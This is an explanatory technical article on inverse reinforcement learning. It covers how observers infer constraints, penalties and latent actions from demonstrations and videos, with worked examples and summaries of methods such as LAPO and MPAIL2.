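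Suppose we expect someone to cross a yard on 60 percent of trips, follow the road on 30 percent and go round a lake on 10 percent. They then follow the road ten times in a row, which has a probability of about 6 in a million. If we assume the lake route is forbidden, the probability rises only to 17 in a million, but if we assume the yard is forbidden, it rises to 5.6 percent. A ban on crossing the yard is the better explanation because the yard was the more attractive route.

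Forbidding both routes raises the probability to 100 percent. In general, the likelihood is highest if we forbid everything the agent didn't do, so the observer needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted trajectories, which depends on the proportion of each trajectory but not on the number observed. Forbidding the yard reduces this divergence from 1.20 to 0.29, and forbidding the lake route as well reduces it to zero. With their usual threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would forbid both routes, even after a single trip.

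False constraints were indeed common with few demonstrations and a low threshold. With 100 demonstrations on a 9 × 9 grid, the algorithm correctly found forbidden states, actions and terrain features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading for the lower-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

They also learned a reward from walks without an obstacle, then tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers walking around one. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist.

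The method requires every demonstration to obey every constraint, so a single mistaken step onto a forbidden square would prevent it from finding that constraint. Dong and Wang's noisy states are errors of this kind.

### When a constraint looks like a penalty

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that could earn 10 on a short path but always takes a detour worth 9. The short path passes through a state that the detour avoids. That state may be forbidden or carry any penalty greater than 1. An exactly optimal agent behaves the same in all these cases, so more demonstrations of the same task won't distinguish between them.

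A change in the rewards can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the penalty is 1.5, and the detour in a new task is worth only 8. An agent that faces the penalty takes the short path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while an agent that faces a constraint still takes the detour.

If the agent is soft-optimal, how often it takes each path in the original task is also evidence about the penalty. With σ = 1, an agent would take the short path 38 percent of the time if the penalty were 1.5, and about once in 8,100 trips if it were 10. An observer who never sees the agent take the short path can therefore rule out small penalties, but can't distinguish a very large penalty from a constraint.

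Some constraints limit only the expected total cost, such as a driver's average fuel use. In a given environment, the best policy under such a limit also maximizes the reward minus a suitable multiple of the cost. The multiple depends on the environment, so a penalty that reproduces the agent's behaviour in one environment may be too high or too low in another. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an agent is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward or doing both. Most methods avoid the problem by assuming that the observer knows the reward.

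### Constraints from safe behaviour alone

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the list of possible constraints with a neural network to handle continuous states and actions. Training such a network usually involves trying out policies, which may break the constraint the observer is trying to learn.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only demonstrations that obey the constraint. Their method estimates the transitions from these demonstrations, then slightly changes the expert's actions over a short stretch and simulates the result. The changed stretch may earn more than the expert's, counting both the rewards along the way and the best permitted return from the state where it ends. If so, it must break a constraint somewhere, because an optimal expert would otherwise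 have taken it. The method trains a neural network to mark such stretches as forbidden.

In four simulated mazes, the learned regions had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received potentially unsafe data, reached 0.43. For every method, the test marked the highest-scoring 15 percent of positions as forbidden, so it didn't measure how well the methods estimate the size of the region. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the new constraints committed 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE, although they earned less reward on some robots.

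The argument assumes that the expert is optimal and that the observer knows the reward. If the expert overlooks a shortcut, the method will classify the shortcut as forbidden. It will do the same to a bad route if an error in the estimated transitions makes that route look good.

Even a constraint that fits perfectly may not carry over to a new environment. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. A careful driver avoids being 30 metres from a wall at that speed, as well as the wall itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that inferred constraints include every state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure.

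With brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it could stop in 25 metres, and the old constraint would be too cautious. A possible remedy is to learn a constraint from each of several agents with different dynamics and keep only the states that every constraint forbids.

### When nobody recorded the actions

An observer with only a video sees the states but not the actions. In the two-state world, this makes no difference if both actions always work, because the agent's next state shows which action it chose. But suppose "switch" works half the time, and the agent in A presses it 70 percent of the time. We see the agent leave A in 35 percent of the periods it starts there. If we think the switch always works, we conclude that the agent presses it only 35 percent of the time and prefers A, when it really prefers B.

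Data from B can correct this mistake. If the reward depends only on the state, a soft-optimal agent chooses to stay in B as often as it tries to leave A, which is 70 percent of the time. It tries to leave B in the other 30 percent of periods, and half of those attempts succeed, so it leaves in 15 percent of periods. The rates at which it leaves A and B, 35 and 15 percent, add up to the switch's success rate of 50 percent. This correction works only if the switch is equally reliable in both states.

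A more general solution is an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action from the states before and after it. By Bayes' rule,

P(a|s,s′) ∝ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

The estimate therefore depends on the policy as well as the transitions. When the agent stays in A in the example, there is a 54 percent chance that it pressed "switch" and the switch failed. The chance would be 11 percent for an agent that presses "switch" only 20 percent of the time. A model trained on one agent's recorded actions may therefore mislabel another agent's actions.

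Several methods train an inverse dynamics model on a small set of recordings with known actions, then use it to label the actions in a much larger set of videos. Others collect the labelled examples by having an agent act in the environment. Both approaches require a list of the possible actions.

### Learning a set of actions from video

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced LAPO, a method that discovers actions without any labels. It trains two neural networks together. The first takes two successive video frames and produces a code, called a latent action. The second predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Training minimizes the prediction error.

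The first network could copy the whole second frame into the code. To prevent this, Schmidt and Jiang restrict the code to entries from a limited codebook. The second network already has the first frame, so the code only needs to describe what changed, and the agent's action is often the shortest description of the change.

In a test on videos of expert play in 16 games, LAPO trained a policy to choose the same codes as the expert. With fewer than 256 labelled examples for translating codes into real actions, this policy matched one that had learned from scratch over 4 million steps. After 4 million steps of training in the games, LAPO's policy matched the expert's performance, whereas learning from scratch reached 44 percent of it.

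LAPO imitates the expert and doesn't infer a reward, but its second network predicts where each latent action leads. An observer could use these predictions as the transition tables for inverse reinforcement learning. The names of the actions don't matter if the reward depends only on the state, because the optimality condition compares the agent's choice with every alternative.

However, a video can't show the effects of actions that the agent never takes. If the agent always goes to B and stays there, the video shows only one next state from A and one from B, and the second network can predict both without any code. So an exactly optimal agent, whose choices are usually the easiest to interpret, may reveal nothing about its alternatives.

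### What fixes the number and meaning of latent actions

*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives conditions under which each real action corresponds to exactly one code. If those conditions don't hold, code 1 might mean "left" in one part of the environment and "right" in another. The second network could still predict every frame, because its input shows where the agent is. In one of Schmidt and Jiang's games, each real action had four separate clusters of codes.

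Lachapelle's theorem assumes unlimited data and transitions that are certain and change continuously with the state. It also adds a term to the training objective that favours definite codes over random ones. Three further conditions then fix the codes:

- Different actions must always have different effects.
- The states in which the agent takes any given action must form a connected region.
- The regions for any two actions must overlap.

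The first network's code probabilities change continuously with the frames, but at the optimum each is either 0 or 1. They can't jump between these values within a connected region, so an action keeps the same code throughout its region. Two actions can't share a code either, because the second network would then have to predict two different next frames from the same input in the states where their regions overlap.

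The codebook must have at least as many codes as there are actions. It can have more, because the theorem implies that the extra codes remain unused for the agent's own transitions, so the observer doesn't need to know the exact number of actions. The observer still needs a few labelled examples to match the codes to real actions.

The grids discussed so far don't meet these conditions. Separate squares don't form a connected region, so the codes can change meaning from one square to the next. In a corner, moving into either wall leaves the agent in place, so those two actions have the same effect.

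### Distractors

Latent action models can also encode other changes in a video as actions. Suppose an agent moves one pixel left or right at random, while the background independently shifts two pixels left or right. If the codebook has two entries, using them to encode the agent's movement leaves an average squared error of 4 from the background, while using them to encode the background's movement leaves an error of 1 from the agent. Training therefore favours encoding the background. With four entries, the codes would describe both movements, and the observer would count four actions instead of two.

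*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear version of the problem and connects it to principal component analysis, which summarizes data by the directions in which they vary most. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) lists several attempts to focus the codes on the agent, including adding descriptions of the task, tracking how each part of the image moves, and combining several camera angles.

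A small number of labelled actions helps considerably. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) tested LAPO on videos where distracting movements were correlated with the agent's actions, and LAPO struggled. A modified version doubled its performance but still did worse than LAPO without distractors. Using true action labels for as little as 2.5 percent of the data during training improved performance significantly further. *LAFP* (2026) reports that studies of limited labelling consistently find that labelling about 10 percent of the data helps greatly.

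A model can learn to ignore distractors when every action is labelled. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trains a network to represent images so that another network can recover the recorded action from two successive representations. When one dot moved in response to the actions and another moved at random, the representation kept the first dot's two coordinates and dropped the second dot's.

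Something an agent can't control may still influence its choices. A driver doesn't control a traffic light, but leaving the light out of the representation would make it hard to explain why the driver stops.

### Inferring a reward from observations on a real robot

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) presents MPAIL2, a method that infers a reward without trying to identify the demonstrator's actions. MPAIL2 assigns a reward to each pair of successive observations. Training raises the reward for pairs in the demonstrations and lowers it for pairs in the robot's own experience.

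The robot knows its own actions, so it can learn their effects by practising. It uses the resulting world model to simulate plans and favours those with the highest inferred reward. Each attempt provides new data for both the reward and the world model.

Han and colleagues trained robot arms from scratch on three tasks, with three training runs per task. These are the average success rates at the best checkpoint, with the rate at the end of training in brackets for MPAIL2:

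| Task | MPAIL2 | Imitation with recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% (62%) | 94% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 82% (68%) | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% (35%) | 34% |

The pick-and-place task took less than 40 minutes of training. A reinforcement-learning method that also received the demonstrator's actions and a hand-written reward never succeeded at any of the three tasks. The best checkpoints' success rates are higher than a user could expect, because Han and colleagues chose those checkpoints after measuring their success.

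Removing planning reduced the success rate on the pick-and-place task to 16 percent, and also removing the world model reduced it to zero.

These results show that a robot can learn a task without access to the demonstrator's actions, but not that it found the demonstrator's reward, since the inferred reward only has to distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts. People also operated the robots to produce the demonstrations, so the demonstrator and the learner had the same available actions. If a person had used their own hands, the robot might have had no action that produced the same result.

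### Compared with choosing from a list

Dong and Wang's action selector, which picks an unknown action's effect from a list, makes different assumptions from the methods above:

| Method | What the observer needs | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and Wang's selector | A nearly optimal policy and a list that includes the true effect | Several candidates fit, or none is correct |
| Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference | The reward, the transitions and demonstrations without violations | The agent avoids something for another reason |
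| Inverse dynamics model | Some recorded actions | Different actions lead to the same state |
| LAPO | Videos in which the agent varies its actions | Other movements dominate the video |
| MPAIL2 | Demonstrations and a robot that can practise | The robot can't reproduce what it sees |

Reddy and colleagues' action-intent prior also relies on a list, which consists of the effects of the real actions.

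The selector uses records of which button the agent presses in each state, while LAPO uses only records of what happens next. Having both can make it easy to identify what a button does. For example, if we know that a button moves the agent either right or diagonally, and that random slips are never diagonal, then one diagonal move after the agent presses it shows that the button moves the agent diagonally, however badly the agent plans.

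If the agent never presses the button, LAPO can't learn what the button does. An observer selecting from a list of candidate effects can still rule out any that would have made the button clearly worth pressing.
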